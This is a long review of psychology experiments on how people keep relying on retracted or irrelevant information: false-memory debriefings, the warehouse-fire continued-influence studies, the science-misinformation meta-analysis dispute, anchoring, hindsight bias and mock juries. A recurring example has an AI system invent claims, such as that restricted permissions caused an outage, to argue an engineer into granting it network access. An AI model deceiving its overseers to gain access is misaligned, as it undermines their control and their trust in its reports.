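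In *Unringing the bell*, Greene, Ryan and colleagues (2024) gave people more personal false information and then tried to retract it. With the help of a relative, usually the mother, they told 123 people a false story about getting lost in a shopping centre at the age of five. The participants read it among three true stories from their childhood, then tried to remember more about all four in two interviews a week or two apart. By the end, 14 percent said they remembered getting lost, and another 52 percent did not remember it but believed it had happened.

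The interviewer then explained that the researchers had made the event up, why they had done so and how memory can be distorted. Immediately afterwards, only 7 percent said they believed the event had happened. The memories faded more slowly, and 11 percent still said they remembered it. Three days later, 6 percent of the 101 people who answered a follow-up survey said they remembered it.

Most of the people who still remembered the event no longer believed it had happened. Psychologists call this a nonbelieved memory. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget remembered a kidnapper attacking him in childhood, and the memory stayed vivid after he learned that his nanny had invented the story. Clark, Nash and colleagues (2012), in *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events*, produced such memories with doctored videos that appeared to show participants doing things they had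 never done. After a debriefing, participants believed less strongly that they had done these things, but they kept something like a memory of them.

Greene and colleagues also asked seven of the eight people who still believed the story why they did. Four thought their relative was mistaken, and nobody accused the researchers of lying. One said the event felt real because "we've spent so much time talking about this memory". At least two participants may really have got lost as children on another occasion.

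That last possibility makes the 7 percent hard to interpret. Many children get lost in shops, and Greene and colleagues had no comparison group that never heard the story, so nobody knows how many people would have believed they had been lost anyway. They also asked people directly what they remembered and believed, just after explaining that the event was false. Ross and Anderson measured whether the discredited information still affected people's predictions, which is more revealing because someone could sincerely say she was never lost in a shopping centre and still feel a little less sure that her mother kept an eye on her.

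Greene and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment in which Aileen Oeberst and her colleagues used heavy suggestion while interviewing people about false childhood events. Oeberst's team then explained that memories can come from photographs or family stories and that people partly reconstruct what they remember. The share of participants with a false memory fell from 56 to 23 percent, but about 60 percent still accepted that the event had happened. A year later, though they had since been fully debriefed, about a quarter still accepted or remembered it. The two experiments used different events and methods of suggestion, so the contrast is only tentative. It does fit the jacket and camera result, in which a general lesson about memory had much less effect than a plain statement of what was false.

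Researchers who ask only what people believe can also miss feelings that outlast those beliefs. Sherman and Kim (2002), in *Affective Perseverance*, taught participants pleasant or unpleasant English meanings for Chinese characters and then told them that the meanings were wrong. Participants' feelings about the characters persisted. The engineer might likewise reject everything the AI system told her about the network and still like the idea of giving the system access.

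## Experiments that retract a reported fact

Readers of a withdrawn newspaper story, unlike a student whose experimenter admits to inventing her test score, may not learn how the mistake happened, and they still want to understand an event that really happened. Psychologists study this situation by giving people a short news report and later telling them that one of its facts was false. Many people keep relying on the fact even after they have read and understood the retraction. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

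### The warehouse fire

The standard story in these experiments is about a fire at a stationery warehouse. Wilkes and Leatherbarrow used the first version in 1988, and Johnson and Seifert made it well known in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994). Johnson and Seifert had already described similar experiments in two conference papers. In the first, *Memory and Discredited Information* (1992), 64 students read a booklet of 13 messages, one to a page, without turning back.

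Early on, a fire captain suggests that a short circuit in a closet started the fire. In the fifth message, a police investigator says he has reports that cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders were in the closet. Later messages describe thick, oily smoke, explosions, and toxic fumes that put two firefighters in hospital. The investigator also sends a second message saying that the closet had been empty. Some students read this retraction on the page after his first message, and others read it near the end. A control group never read about paint or gas, because in their booklet the investigator said from the start that the closet was empty.

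After a ten-minute break, the students answered ten questions about facts in the story and ten that required inferences, such as "What could have caused the explosions?" A rater who did not know which booklet each student had read counted the inferences consistent with carelessly stored paint and gas. On average, students who read the late retraction made 3.5 of these inferences, those who read the immediate one made 4.0, and the control group made 1.3. More than 90 percent of each retraction group remembered the retraction.

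This experiment had no group that read about the paint and gas without a retraction, so it could not show whether the retraction helped. Johnson and Seifert (1993) included such a group in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*. In their first experiment, with 61 students, those who read no retraction averaged 3.9 inferences about the materials, and those who read one averaged 3.4. A third group, who read that the closet was empty and that a shop across the street sold paint and gas cylinders, averaged 1.1. On these averages, 83 percent of the false report's effect survived the retraction, and the small reduction could easily have been chance.

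When Johnson and Seifert asked the students directly what caused the fire, only 13 percent across all three groups named the paint and gas. Others blamed the wiring or arson, or left the answer blank. Asking only that question would have missed most of the false report's influence, which was stronger when students had to explain the explosions and fumes. A short circuit alone does not explain those well.

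### Naming another cause

In their second experiment, with 81 students, Johnson and Seifert tested whether a retraction works better if readers also learn of another possible cause. One group read only that the closet had been empty. A second group read this and then learned that firefighters had found gasoline-soaked rags and emptied steel drums in the storage hall. A third group read about the rags and drums but never about the paint and gas.

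| What the students read | Inferences about paint and gas | Inferences about arson | Direct mentions of paint and gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, no retraction | 4.32 | 1.47 | 3.47 |
| Paint and gas, then a bare denial | 4.14 | 1.33 | 3.71 |
| Paint and gas, then a denial and signs of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| Signs of arson only | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0.29 |

The denial alone made almost no difference. Students who also read about signs of arson made nearly as few inferences about paint and gas as students who had never heard of either. The signs of arson let them explain the explosions and fumes without the closet. The count for students who read only about arson is above zero because the rater also counted answers that blamed carelessness.

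The last column shows that students who had an alternative cause still mentioned the paint and gas more than three times on average, without adding that the report was wrong. Some of these mentions come from a test in which students wrote down what they remembered of the story, so they may reflect memory of the message more than belief in it.

Connor Desai and Reimers (2018) repeated the experiment online in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, running four experiments with between 75 and 166 people each. A bare denial significantly reduced use of the false report in two of the experiments but not in the other two. Two experiments included a group who read both a denial and an alternative cause, and in both, this group used the false report significantly less than people who read no retraction. But the evidence that adding an alternative worked better than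 a bare denial was mixed. Connor Desai and Reimers suggest that a bare denial has a small effect, which studies in this area are usually too small to detect consistently.

The engineer deciding on an AI system's network access may face the same problem. If the system tells her that restricted permissions caused last month's outage, and a colleague replies only that they didn't, she still has only one explanation for the outage. Her colleague would help more by finding out what did cause it.

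### Why people keep using the retracted fact

An immediate retraction worked no better than a later one. This is evidence against one early explanation, that people cannot trace and undo all the conclusions they drew before a retraction, because readers of an immediate retraction have had less time to draw conclusions. Students who read the immediate retraction learned about the smoke, explosions and fumes only afterwards, but still explained them with materials they had already read were not there.

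Johnson and Seifert preferred to explain the effect by a gap in the reader's mental model, the reader's picture of what happened and why. Retracting the paint and gas leaves the explosions unexplained, and a reader may find a complete but false account more satisfying than a true but incomplete one. This explains why an alternative cause helps. It also fits the result for students who read about the shop across the street. Four out of five remembered what the shop sold, but they rarely used this to explain the fire, so having heard of paint and gas was not enough to make students use them in their explanations.

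Another explanation is that readers remember both the original claim and its retraction but don't work out what the retraction changes in the rest of the story. If so, connecting the two for them should help. In *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, which tracked readers' eye movements over new fictional news stories, retracted information still influenced readers' inferences, but significantly less when the text explicitly reminded them of the original claim. Readers who got the reminder also had better memory for the original cause, the alternative and the retraction.

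A third explanation is that people make the error when they retrieve the false report but not its correction. *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* describes this view, in which memories compete for activation. A question about explosions readily brings gas cylinders to mind because they are familiar from the story and fit the question. Remembering that the investigator withdrew the report takes a separate, more deliberate effort.

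Some psychologists worried that repeating a false claim in order to correct it would make the claim more familiar and therefore more believable. The finding that corrections work better when they remind people of the false claim is evidence against this. But it doesn't rule out that people retrieve the claim automatically, since a reminder could strengthen the claim's link to the correction more than it strengthens the claim itself.

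In two of Connor Desai and Reimers's experiments, one group never read the original message about paint and gas. They learned of it only when the investigator wrote that a closet "reportedly containing" these things had been empty. Yet they used the paint and gas to explain the fire about as often as people who had read the original message and its retraction. This is hard to reconcile with the mental-model account, because the group had no chance to build an explanation around the paint and gas before learning that the report was wrong. Connor Desai and Reimers suggest that people search their memory for a possible cause and find one without also recalling that it was false.

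These explanations are compatible, because a gap in the story could make the reader need an answer while ease of retrieval determines which answer the reader gives. The experiments do rule out failure to notice the retraction as the only cause of the error.

### Two averages that seem to conflict

Two meta-analyses of this research give very different impressions. Chan, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Debunking*, combined 52 samples with 6,878 participants and found that false information persisted strongly after correction, with d between 0.75 and 1.06. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found an effect of r = −.05, barely distinguishable from zero.

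The two numbers are in different units, but an r of .05 corresponds to a d of about 0.10 when the groups are of equal size. By Chan and colleagues' figures, the average person who received a correction relied on the false claim more than did 77 to 86 percent of people who had never heard it. With a d of 0.10, that would be only 54 percent. The two results therefore disagree, as long as both compare the same groups.

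A persistence effect measures the influence a false claim still has after correction, by comparing people who read the claim and its correction with people who never read the claim. Walter and Tukachinsky's figure probably measures the same thing. They conclude from it that correction "does not entirely eliminate the effect of misinformation", which makes sense only if they measured what was left after the correction. Their figure is negative, which means that corrected people were still slightly worse off than people who never read the claim.

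The effect that remains after a correction also depends on the size of the original effect. In the research that Chan and colleagues combined, the false information initially had enormous effects, with d between 2.41 and 3.08. A correction could remove two thirds of such an effect and still leave a d of nearly 1. Most claims that people meet outside a laboratory probably affect them much less. A remaining d of 0.10 could be a small part of a large effect or nearly all of a small one, so we can't tell from the two averages which set of corrections worked better.

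Results can also differ widely between studies even when their average is near zero. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they were coherent, fitted the audience's worldview or came from whoever had made the false claim. They worked worse when the original source was credible, when people had heard the claim several times, or when time passed before the correction. A collection with many cases that favour correction will have a much lower average than one made up mostly of stories like the warehouse fire.

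Chan and colleagues also found that false information persisted more when people had come up with reasons to support it, as the students who explained the firefighters' success had. More detailed corrections were associated with more successful debunking but also with more persistence. This correlation across studies does not show that the detail caused the persistence, since researchers may have written more detailed corrections for claims that were harder to correct.

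### The dispute over science misinformation

In 2023, two of the same researchers, Chan and Albarracín, published a less encouraging result in *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation*. They concluded that attempts to debunk false scientific claims, such as the claim that COVID-19 vaccines contained microchips, "were, on average, not successful". They first reported an average effect of d = 0.19, then revised it to 0.11 (95 percent confidence interval −0.04 to 0.26) after fixing some coding errors.

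Chan and Albarracín got this figure by averaging the effects of corrections, counted as positive, with the influence that remained after correction, counted as negative, so it doesn't measure the difference a correction makes. Simmons (2025) objected to this method in *Meaningless Means #4*, a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada. He gave the example of a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Averaging the five pounds she lost with the five she didn't would give zero, which would wrongly suggest that the diet had no effect.

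When Simmons separated the two kinds of effect, he found that corrections changed beliefs (d = 0.48) and that some false belief persisted (d = 0.39, which he counts as negative). He advises readers not to cite either number, because the studies behind each differ too much for a meaningful average. In October 2025, Butler, DeGutis and colleagues made the same objection in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. They estimated that 35 percent of the papers they checked had cited the 2023 article as evidence that corrections do little or nothing.

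In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracín (2025) defended combining correction and persistence effects into one number. Their main aim had been to learn what makes corrections more or less successful, and because only 28 percent of the experiments reported both effects, combining them made more of the data usable. The combined number was meant to show which effect was stronger, with zero as a tie. They also checked the 52 citing papers and found six that made the mistaken claim, whereas Butler and colleagues had counted 18. They estimated the effect of correction alone at d = 0.39, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.50.

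The critics are right about the limits of the combined number. In the first version of the invented burglary trial, the instruction removed 5 points of the confession's effect and left 15. Averaging +5 and −15 gives −5, which would count as a backfire on Chan and Albarracín's scale even though the instruction helped. A correction that removed exactly half of a false claim's effect would score zero. In the real data, the combined number also depends on how many studies happened to measure each kind of effect.

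Chan and Albarracín argue more convincingly that studies of correction seem to go unpublished when the correction fails, as do studies of persistence when little persists. They favor combining the two sets partly because the results then look more balanced, but combining them doesn't recover the missing studies. The gaps in both sets suggest that the 0.39 for correction and the separate figure for persistence are both too high.

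Neither side now claims that corrections of scientific misinformation do nothing or that they fully succeed. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, concludes that debunking in general reduces false beliefs but does not eliminate them.

### Retracted stories about people

People seem to find it easier to disregard a false report about a stranger's character than one about the cause of a fire. In an experiment by Ecker and Rodricks, participants read that a fictitious student had slapped his girlfriend. When the researchers retracted the report, participants' opinion of him recovered completely.

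Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) ran three more experiments for *Did he or didn't he?*, published in PLOS One. Their participants read 27 statements about a man named John, most of them dull. In the first experiment, with 301 people, one statement said that John had had an affair with his best friend's wife. Soon afterwards, participants read a statement that fitted with the affair, such as one saying that John and his wife had seen a marriage therapist. Some then read that there had been no affair. A control group read a harmless statement in place of the one about the affair. The other two experiments used different accusations.

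Participants still held the retracted accusation against John in one experiment, but in the other two they judged him as if they had never read it. The researchers had included the supporting statement to make the accusation part of a connected story, like the paint and gas in the warehouse, and had asked for only one rating, at the end. In an earlier study, they had found no continued influence in four experiments, but they had asked participants to update their ratings repeatedly, which might have drawn attention to the retraction. The repeated ratings were probably not the only reason for that result, since asking for a single rating did not reliably produce the effect either.

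A retracted accusation sometimes continues to influence people. Mickelberg and colleagues cite an experiment by Emily Thorson in which a false report that a politician had taken money from a convicted felon still harmed him after it was corrected, but only among people who supported the other party. In another study, a withdrawn diagnosis of schizophrenia or depression still affected how people judged a patient. Both the accusation and the diagnosis matched something people may already have believed about a group. John belongs to no group that participants had reason to dislike. Retracting an accusation against him also leaves nothing unexplained, whereas the explosions in the warehouse still need a cause.

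### When keeping some of the belief is reasonable

All of this research judges people against someone who never heard the false report. Connor Desai, Pilditch and Madsen argued in 2020 that some continued influence is rational, because a retraction may itself be unreliable. Readers of the warehouse story, for example, get two contradictory messages and no explanation of the investigator's initial mistake.

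Bayes' theorem shows how strongly she should believe the report. Suppose that before reading about the closet, she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it held paint and gas, or odds of 1 to 9. She updates by multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the new evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If she thinks the investigator is nine times as likely to report paint and gas when they were there as when they weren't, the odds become 9 to 9, or 50 percent.

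Then she reads the retraction. If she finds it exactly as trustworthy as the first message, she divides the odds by nine and returns to 10 percent. But if she suspects that the owner pressured the investigator, she might think the retraction only three times as likely if the closet was empty as if it was not. The odds are then 3 to 9, or 25 percent. This leaves 15 points of residual influence, even though she has made no mistake. If the retraction is much better evidence than the original report, with a ratio of 27, she should end up below 4 percent. She would then be surer that the closet was empty than she was before she read anything, and she would not be wrong to correct that far.

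The argument applies especially strongly to the original experiments because their control groups read a message saying that the closet was empty, which nobody later contradicted. With the same numbers, that message would lower their estimate from 10 percent to about 1 percent, while students who read two equally trustworthy but conflicting messages should end up at 10 percent. A perfectly rational reader would therefore show some continued influence in these experiments even if she trusted the retraction as much as the report.

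Bayes' theorem also fits some of the other findings. By the theorem, the order of two pieces of evidence should not matter, and immediate retractions worked no better than late ones. People who learned of the paint and gas only through the retraction still learned that someone had reported them, so it makes sense that they answered much like people who had read both the report and its retraction. Signs of arson should also lower the probability of paint and gas, because arson is another explanation for the explosions. People asked what "could have" caused an explosion may mention possibilities they think are fairly unlikely.

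The calculation changes if the retraction explains the error. If the investigator says that he misread a report about a different building, his first message is no longer evidence about this closet, and the reader has no reason to stay above 10 percent. The debriefing experiments come close to this case, because the students accepted that the experimenters had made up the evidence and so should have given it no weight. The argument fits Wegner, Coulton and Wenzlaff's experiment even less well, because the participants knew their feedback was false before they heard it.

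The argument also doesn't explain why a reminder of the original claim makes a retraction more effective. The reminder contains no new evidence about what happened, so it should not change a rational reader's beliefs unless she had forgotten something. The same is true of a delay before the correction, yet Walter and Tukachinsky found that delayed corrections were less effective. Hearing one source repeat a claim also adds little evidence, unless the listener mistakes the repetitions for independent confirmation.

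To find out how much of the effect is rational, researchers have to ask people how much they trust each message, then compare how much they still rely on the retracted fact with how much that trust would justify. The engineer can make the same comparison for herself. If the AI system withdraws a claim, she has two statements from a source she doesn't trust and may reasonably be unsure which is true. If a colleague shows her that the system invented the claim, she no longer has that reason to be unsure.

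## Judgement experiments with irrelevant numbers and known outcomes

Readers of the warehouse story had some reason to believe the investigator's report of paint and gas, but psychologists have also tested information that nobody has any reason to believe. In an experiment Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, the researchers spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, in front of each participant. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 percent among people who saw 10 and 45 percent among those who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the difference.

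This is anchoring, the pull of a number one has just considered on a later estimate, even when the number is irrelevant. An anchoring index measures its size by dividing the shift in the estimates by the difference between the anchors:

(45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10) = 20 ÷ 55 ≈ 0.36

An index of 0 would mean that the wheel's numbers had no effect on the estimates, and an index of 1 would mean that the estimates differed by as much as the numbers did. Here the estimates differed by a little over a third as much.

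The index compares two groups that both saw a number, so it does not show how far either group's estimates moved from what they would have been without one. Jacowitz and Kahneman solved this by first collecting estimates from a calibration group that saw no anchor, which serves as the never-exposed group. They then set their anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's estimates, which also kept the anchors from being absurd. An anchor of a million could shift estimates a great deal and still produce an index near zero, because the index divides by the distance between the anchors.

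### Why a number might pull an estimate

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust, but stop too soon. They gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students presumably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards, but by far too little.

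In a later version of this account, a person tests whether the anchor is plausible, moves away from it if not, tests again and stops at the first value that seems plausible. If she thinks anything from 25 to 45 percent is plausible, she will stop at 45 when she starts from 65 and at 25 when she starts from 10. Effort and payment should reduce the anchor's effect because they give her a reason to keep adjusting. A warning that people stop too early should also reduce the effect, while hurry should increase it.

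Others think anchors work through selective retrieval. Someone who asks herself whether the figure could be 65 percent thinks of the many African countries she can name, and bases her estimate on what she recalled. The students who explained why a cautious firefighter succeeded may have done something similar. On this account, payment should help little, since a person who thinks harder may only find more facts of the same kind. A warning should help only if it makes her look for facts against the anchor.

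Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon proposed in 2012 that an anchor distorts the response scale without changing the underlying belief. After someone has thought about the weight of a wolf in pounds, 1,000 pounds seems like more than it did before, so she gives a lower estimate for a giraffe even though she pictures the same giraffe as she would have otherwise. Thinking harder about giraffes would not correct her estimate, but answering in some other form might. If this is the whole explanation, anchoring shows less about people's ability to disregard information than it seems to, because their beliefs never changed.

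Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, ran four studies with 898 people in total to test whether time pressure increases anchoring. They preregistered the studies by publishing their plans before collecting data. In one study, 368 people answered questions such as how many countries belong to the United Nations. Those under time pressure took about four seconds and the others about ten, but the anchors affected both groups about equally. The researchers found no effect of time in the other three studies either.

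In the two studies where people answered on a visual scale or chose between two options, the anchoring effect largely disappeared. This is roughly what the scale-distortion account would predict, but those studies also used unusual tasks, and one had only 60 participants. Röseler and colleagues consider the selective retrieval account falsified because earlier attempts to replicate its evidence failed. They would keep a looser version of the adjustment account, in which people move back and forth instead of steadily away from the anchor.

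### Offering prizes and warnings

Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996), in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, tested whether payment or warnings reduce the effect of an irrelevant number. Students copied down an identification number of about 1,930, judged whether it was higher or lower than the number of doctors in the local phone book, and then estimated the number of doctors. Other students got no identification number. In one experiment, the researchers offered dinner for two for the most accurate answer. Half the students could win it with their estimate of doctors and half with an answer about varieties of rice. The identification number raised estimates of doctors in both groups, and offering the prize for that estimate made no detectable difference to the size of the effect, but with only 58 students the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

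The experiment on warnings had 408 students. Before some of them saw their number, the researchers warned them that a number in one's head can influence later answers and that they should be careful not to let this happen. The researchers also told others the direction of the effect, or gave the warning only after the students had copied the number. They deliberately told one group the wrong direction.

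| What the students received | Average estimate of doctors |
|---|---|
| No number | 219 |
| Number, before any warning | 745 |
| Warned that large numbers raise estimates | 487 |
| Same warning, naming the identification number | 539 |
| Same specific warning, given after copying the number | 501 |
| Warned, wrongly, that large numbers lower estimates | 641 |

Every group that saw a number gave significantly higher estimates than the group that saw none. The warnings did not eliminate the effect, and Wilson and colleagues call them unsuccessful, but the averages suggest that they reduced it. Students who saw the number without a warning averaged 526 higher than the group with no number, while those who received a correct warning before making the comparison averaged 268 to 320 higher, or about half to three fifths of the effect. Estimates varied so much that the differences among the groups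 with a number were not significant when the researchers compared them pair by pair. However, students who heard the warning after giving an estimate lowered it significantly, and students warned of the correct direction gave lower estimates than those warned of the wrong one.

The wrong warning helps to explain why the correct ones did not fully work. Wilson and colleagues argue that people can remove an unwanted influence only if they know it exists, want to remove it, know its direction and size, and can change their answer. The experimenter could tell the students the direction, but nobody could tell them the size and they could not observe it in themselves, so they had to guess how much to correct. In related experiments, researchers bring a personality trait to mind before people judge a stranger, and those who realise this often overcorrect.

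The students underestimated how much the number affected them. Even after the warnings, they rated other people as more susceptible than themselves, and those who said the number had not affected them still averaged 365 doctors. People also cannot easily find out whether they are unusually resistant. Röseler, Weber and colleagues examined more than 50,000 anchored estimates in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* and found that the usual tests do not measure individual susceptibility reliably.

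Later tests have found more evidence that warnings help than that prizes do. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich reported in 2005 that both helped when people supplied their own anchor, but not when the experimenter supplied it. For example, someone asked for the freezing point of vodka may start from 0°C, which she already knows is too high. She therefore knows to adjust downward, and trying harder makes her adjust further.

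In *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, Schley and Weingarten combined 2,601 effects from across the literature and found that anchoring was weaker in studies that offered incentives or tried to reduce the bias. But those studies may have differed from the others in many other ways. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, varied such features directly. Attempts to reduce the bias weakened anchoring, while incentives had little or no effect. Mental load strengthened it, as the adjustment account predicts, although time pressure had not in Röseler's studies. Overall, the results fitted the adjustment account better than the selective retrieval account.

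Knowledge also protects people from anchoring. In another of Wilson's experiments, students drew the number 1,930 from a bag before estimating how many countries belonged to the United Nations. The number raised the estimates of students who said they knew little about the question, but not of those who said they knew a lot. The metastudy likewise found less anchoring among people who felt knowledgeable. An engineer who knows how many hours her team loses to restricted permissions doesn't much need an AI system's figure, but if she has no idea, she may start from that figure even if she doesn't believe it.

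### Hints and plainly random numbers

Anchoring has held up in large replications better than many findings in psychology. *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, by Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, describes the Many Labs project, which tested 13 effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples. Ten effects, including anchoring, replicated consistently. Yarkoni (2013), in *what we can and cant learn from the many labs replication project*, points out that the organisers included some effects because other researchers had already replicated them repeatedly. He thinks that if anchoring had failed to replicate, people would have blamed the project's methods.

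Schley and Weingarten put the average effect at 0.825 standard deviations, and it stayed large after they corrected for unpublished studies. At that size, the average person who sees a high anchor gives a higher estimate than about 80 percent of those who see a low one.

Not all of these results concern irrelevant numbers, though. The Many Labs questions included true hints, such as that San Francisco is more than 1,500 miles from New York, or less than 6,000. Someone who doesn't know the distance should take a hint into account, and she may reasonably assume that nobody would mention 6,000 miles if the answer were 200. Estate agents in a well-known study valued a house more highly when its listing price was higher, but a listing price is some evidence of what a house is worth. Nobody had given these people a reason to disregard the numbers, so their answers don't show a failure to do so.

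The evidence is weaker for numbers that carry no information. Schley and Weingarten found that random anchors had smaller effects or none, and the metastudy found that anchors weakened as they became less informative. The evidence is weakest for incidental anchors, which are numbers that people come across but don't compare with anything. Clayton Critcher and Gilovich reported in 2008 that people expected a phone called the P97 to make a larger share of its sales in Europe than one called the P17. In *Many Labs 2* (2018), Klein, Vianello and colleagues repeated the experiment with far more people and found no effect. *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust*, a post on a blog about replication, reaches the same conclusion about incidental anchors and notes that David Shanks and colleagues did too in 2020, after a meta-analysis and new experiments. These findings cast some doubt on Wilson's other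 experiments, in which copying out numbers for a supposedly unrelated purpose raised later estimates. They do not affect his tests of prizes and warnings, because everyone who had a number in those tests compared it with the number of doctors.

Some random numbers still affect people's judgements. In *Influencing Pain Inferences Using Random Numerical Anchoring*, a randomised trial, participants spun a wheel before rating the pain of a patient they had read about. Ratings were highest among those whose wheel stopped at 8 and lowest among those whose wheel stopped at 2. People whose wheel stopped at a letter gave about the same ratings as people who did not spin at all, so the effect came from the number rather than the spinning. Perhaps a random number has more effect when it would make sense as an answer to the next question.

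When a number from a spun wheel affects people's estimates, it does so without a trusted source or an argument behind it, so distrust alone may not stop the effect. This doesn't establish how large the danger is from an untrusted system, because random anchors are much weaker than hints. The system's figures will usually look like hints, since they are on the right topic and within a plausible range. The simplest protection is for the engineer to write down her own estimate before she sees the system's.

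### Judging as if one did not know the outcome

Unlike many anchors, the outcome of an event is highly relevant information. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once one knows it. Baruch Fischhoff measured it in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975) by giving students a passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group did not learn how the war ended, while each of four other groups read that a different outcome had occurred. All five groups then judged how probable each of the four outcomes had been, given the facts in the passage.

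| Outcome | Probability if not told the outcome | Probability if told it happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Telling people an outcome raised the probability they gave it by 15 to 23 points. Some increase is defensible, because the fact that something happened is slight evidence that it was likely. Fischhoff then ran experiments in which this reasoning could not justify an increase. In one, he asked students who had read an outcome to answer as they would have if they had not known it. In another, he asked them to answer as other students who did not know it would. Both groups still gave the reported outcome a higher probability than people who did not know it. They were trying to disregard what they had read, as a judge asks jurors to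 do, and believed they were doing so.

Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth also asked people to estimate how likely various results were. After the visits, the same people tried to recall their estimates. They tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they now believed had happened. This design needs no comparison group to show what people would have thought without knowing the outcome, because they wrote down their estimates beforehand. The engineer could check herself in the same way by recording her view on access before she reads the system's argument. She would then not have to rely on a memory that the argument may have altered.

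Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.39. The average person who knew an outcome gave it a higher foreseeability rating than about 65 percent of the people who did not know it. The average anchoring effect is much larger, but researchers measure the two so differently that the comparison means little. Some psychologists think people use known outcomes on purpose, in which case the bias would not show that people cannot ignore them.

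### Traders who knew too much

Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, gave people a financial reason to ignore what they knew. They first asked one group of students to predict the 1980 earnings of several real companies from records that ended in 1979. They then showed other students the same records along with the actual 1980 earnings, and asked them to estimate what the first group had predicted. Doing this well required ignoring the actual earnings, but the second group's estimates leaned towards them. Camerer and colleagues called this inability to reproduce the judgement of less-informed people the curse of knowledge.

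Suppose the first group predicted earnings of $2.00 a share and the company actually earned $3.00. An informed student who completely disregarded the result would answer $2.00. For one who answered $2.40, knowing the result would have moved the estimate 40 percent of the way to the actual figure.

The researchers also had informed students trade assets whose payout equalled the first group's average prediction. In the invented example, anyone who paid $2.40 for an asset worth $2.00 would lose money, and anyone who saw the mistake could profit by selling to her. Trading removed about half of the error, which would put the market price in the example at about $2.20, although economists often expect this kind of market discipline to remove errors.

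The improvement seems to have come more from the less biased traders, who traded more and so had more influence over the price, than from traders learning to ignore the earnings. If so, a market can produce a better answer than its average member without making that member better at disregarding what she knows. The engineer who decides alone about network access has no one less biased to correct her, and she may not discover for months that her judgement was wrong.

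## Simulated trials with inadmissible evidence

Unlike the informed traders, who stood to lose money if they could not ignore what they knew, a juror loses nothing by using a confession the judge has struck out. She also has to ignore it while following the witnesses, the lawyers and the judge. Psychologists simulate her situation with mock trials, in which volunteers read, hear or watch an invented case and then give a verdict.

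The University of Chicago Jury Project ran some of the first simulated trials with inadmissible evidence in the 1950s. In one, mock jurors decided how much to award in damages after a car collision. American courts usually keep a driver's liability insurance from the jury, since it has no bearing on whether he drove carelessly. According to *The Law and Psychology of Jury Instructions* (Tanford, 1990), awards averaged $33,000 when jurors heard no evidence of insurance, $37,000 when someone mentioned it, and $46,000 when someone mentioned it and the judge told them to disregard it. The mention alone raised the average by $4,000, while the mention and instruction together raised it by $13,000. Dale Broeder, who reported the result in 1959, concluded that awards would be lower if lawyers made "no such fuss" about insurance.

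This result is striking, but it is weak evidence. Awards differ greatly from jury to jury, and three averages alone are not enough to tell whether a gap of $9,000 is more than chance. Insurance is also an unusual thing to disregard, because jurors think of it on their own. Sklansky describes a project in which researchers videotaped the deliberations of 50 real civil juries in Arizona. Instructions about insurance seemed only partly effective, but jurors often speculated about insurance even when nobody had mentioned it during the trial.

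Tanford takes the result more seriously and cites later experiments as confirmation. He criticises the Supreme Court for describing an instruction to disregard as a "powerful tool" in *Carter v. Kentucky* (1981), a case about jurors who might hold a defendant's silence against him. But not all of the later experiments produced the same result as the one in Chicago.

### What the later experiments found

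In the 33 mock-jury studies Sklansky reviewed, instructions to disregard evidence sometimes worked and sometimes failed, and in five or six studies they backfired in some way. Hardly any specific result has been replicated, even when two studies used the same design.

A 1973 study from the London School of Economics is one of the clearest examples of jurors disregarding evidence when told to. W. R. Cornish and A. P. Sealy told some mock jurors that the defendant had a previous conviction, which made them more likely to find him guilty, but only if the earlier offence was similar to the new one. Instructing jurors to disregard the conviction removed this effect completely in both a rape case and a theft case. Sklansky found that later authors had often misreported this result, writing that the instruction worked only in the rape case, helped slightly, or did nothing.

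Other studies found that jurors disregarded some kinds of evidence better than others. *Jurors' Responses to Unusual Inadmissible Evidence* (Pickel, Karam and Warner, 2009) compared unusual evidence with neutral evidence in two experiments. Jurors ignored the neutral evidence after the judge ruled it inadmissible, but the unusual evidence still made them favour conviction. This is discouraging because lawyers are more likely to fight over memorable evidence.

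In 2006, Steblay and colleagues combined 175 statistical tests from 48 studies. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favoured, and an instruction to ignore it did not eliminate the effect. In a passage Sklansky quotes, they call the remaining effect "small" but "quite robust", and say they found it whether the evidence favoured the prosecution or the defence.

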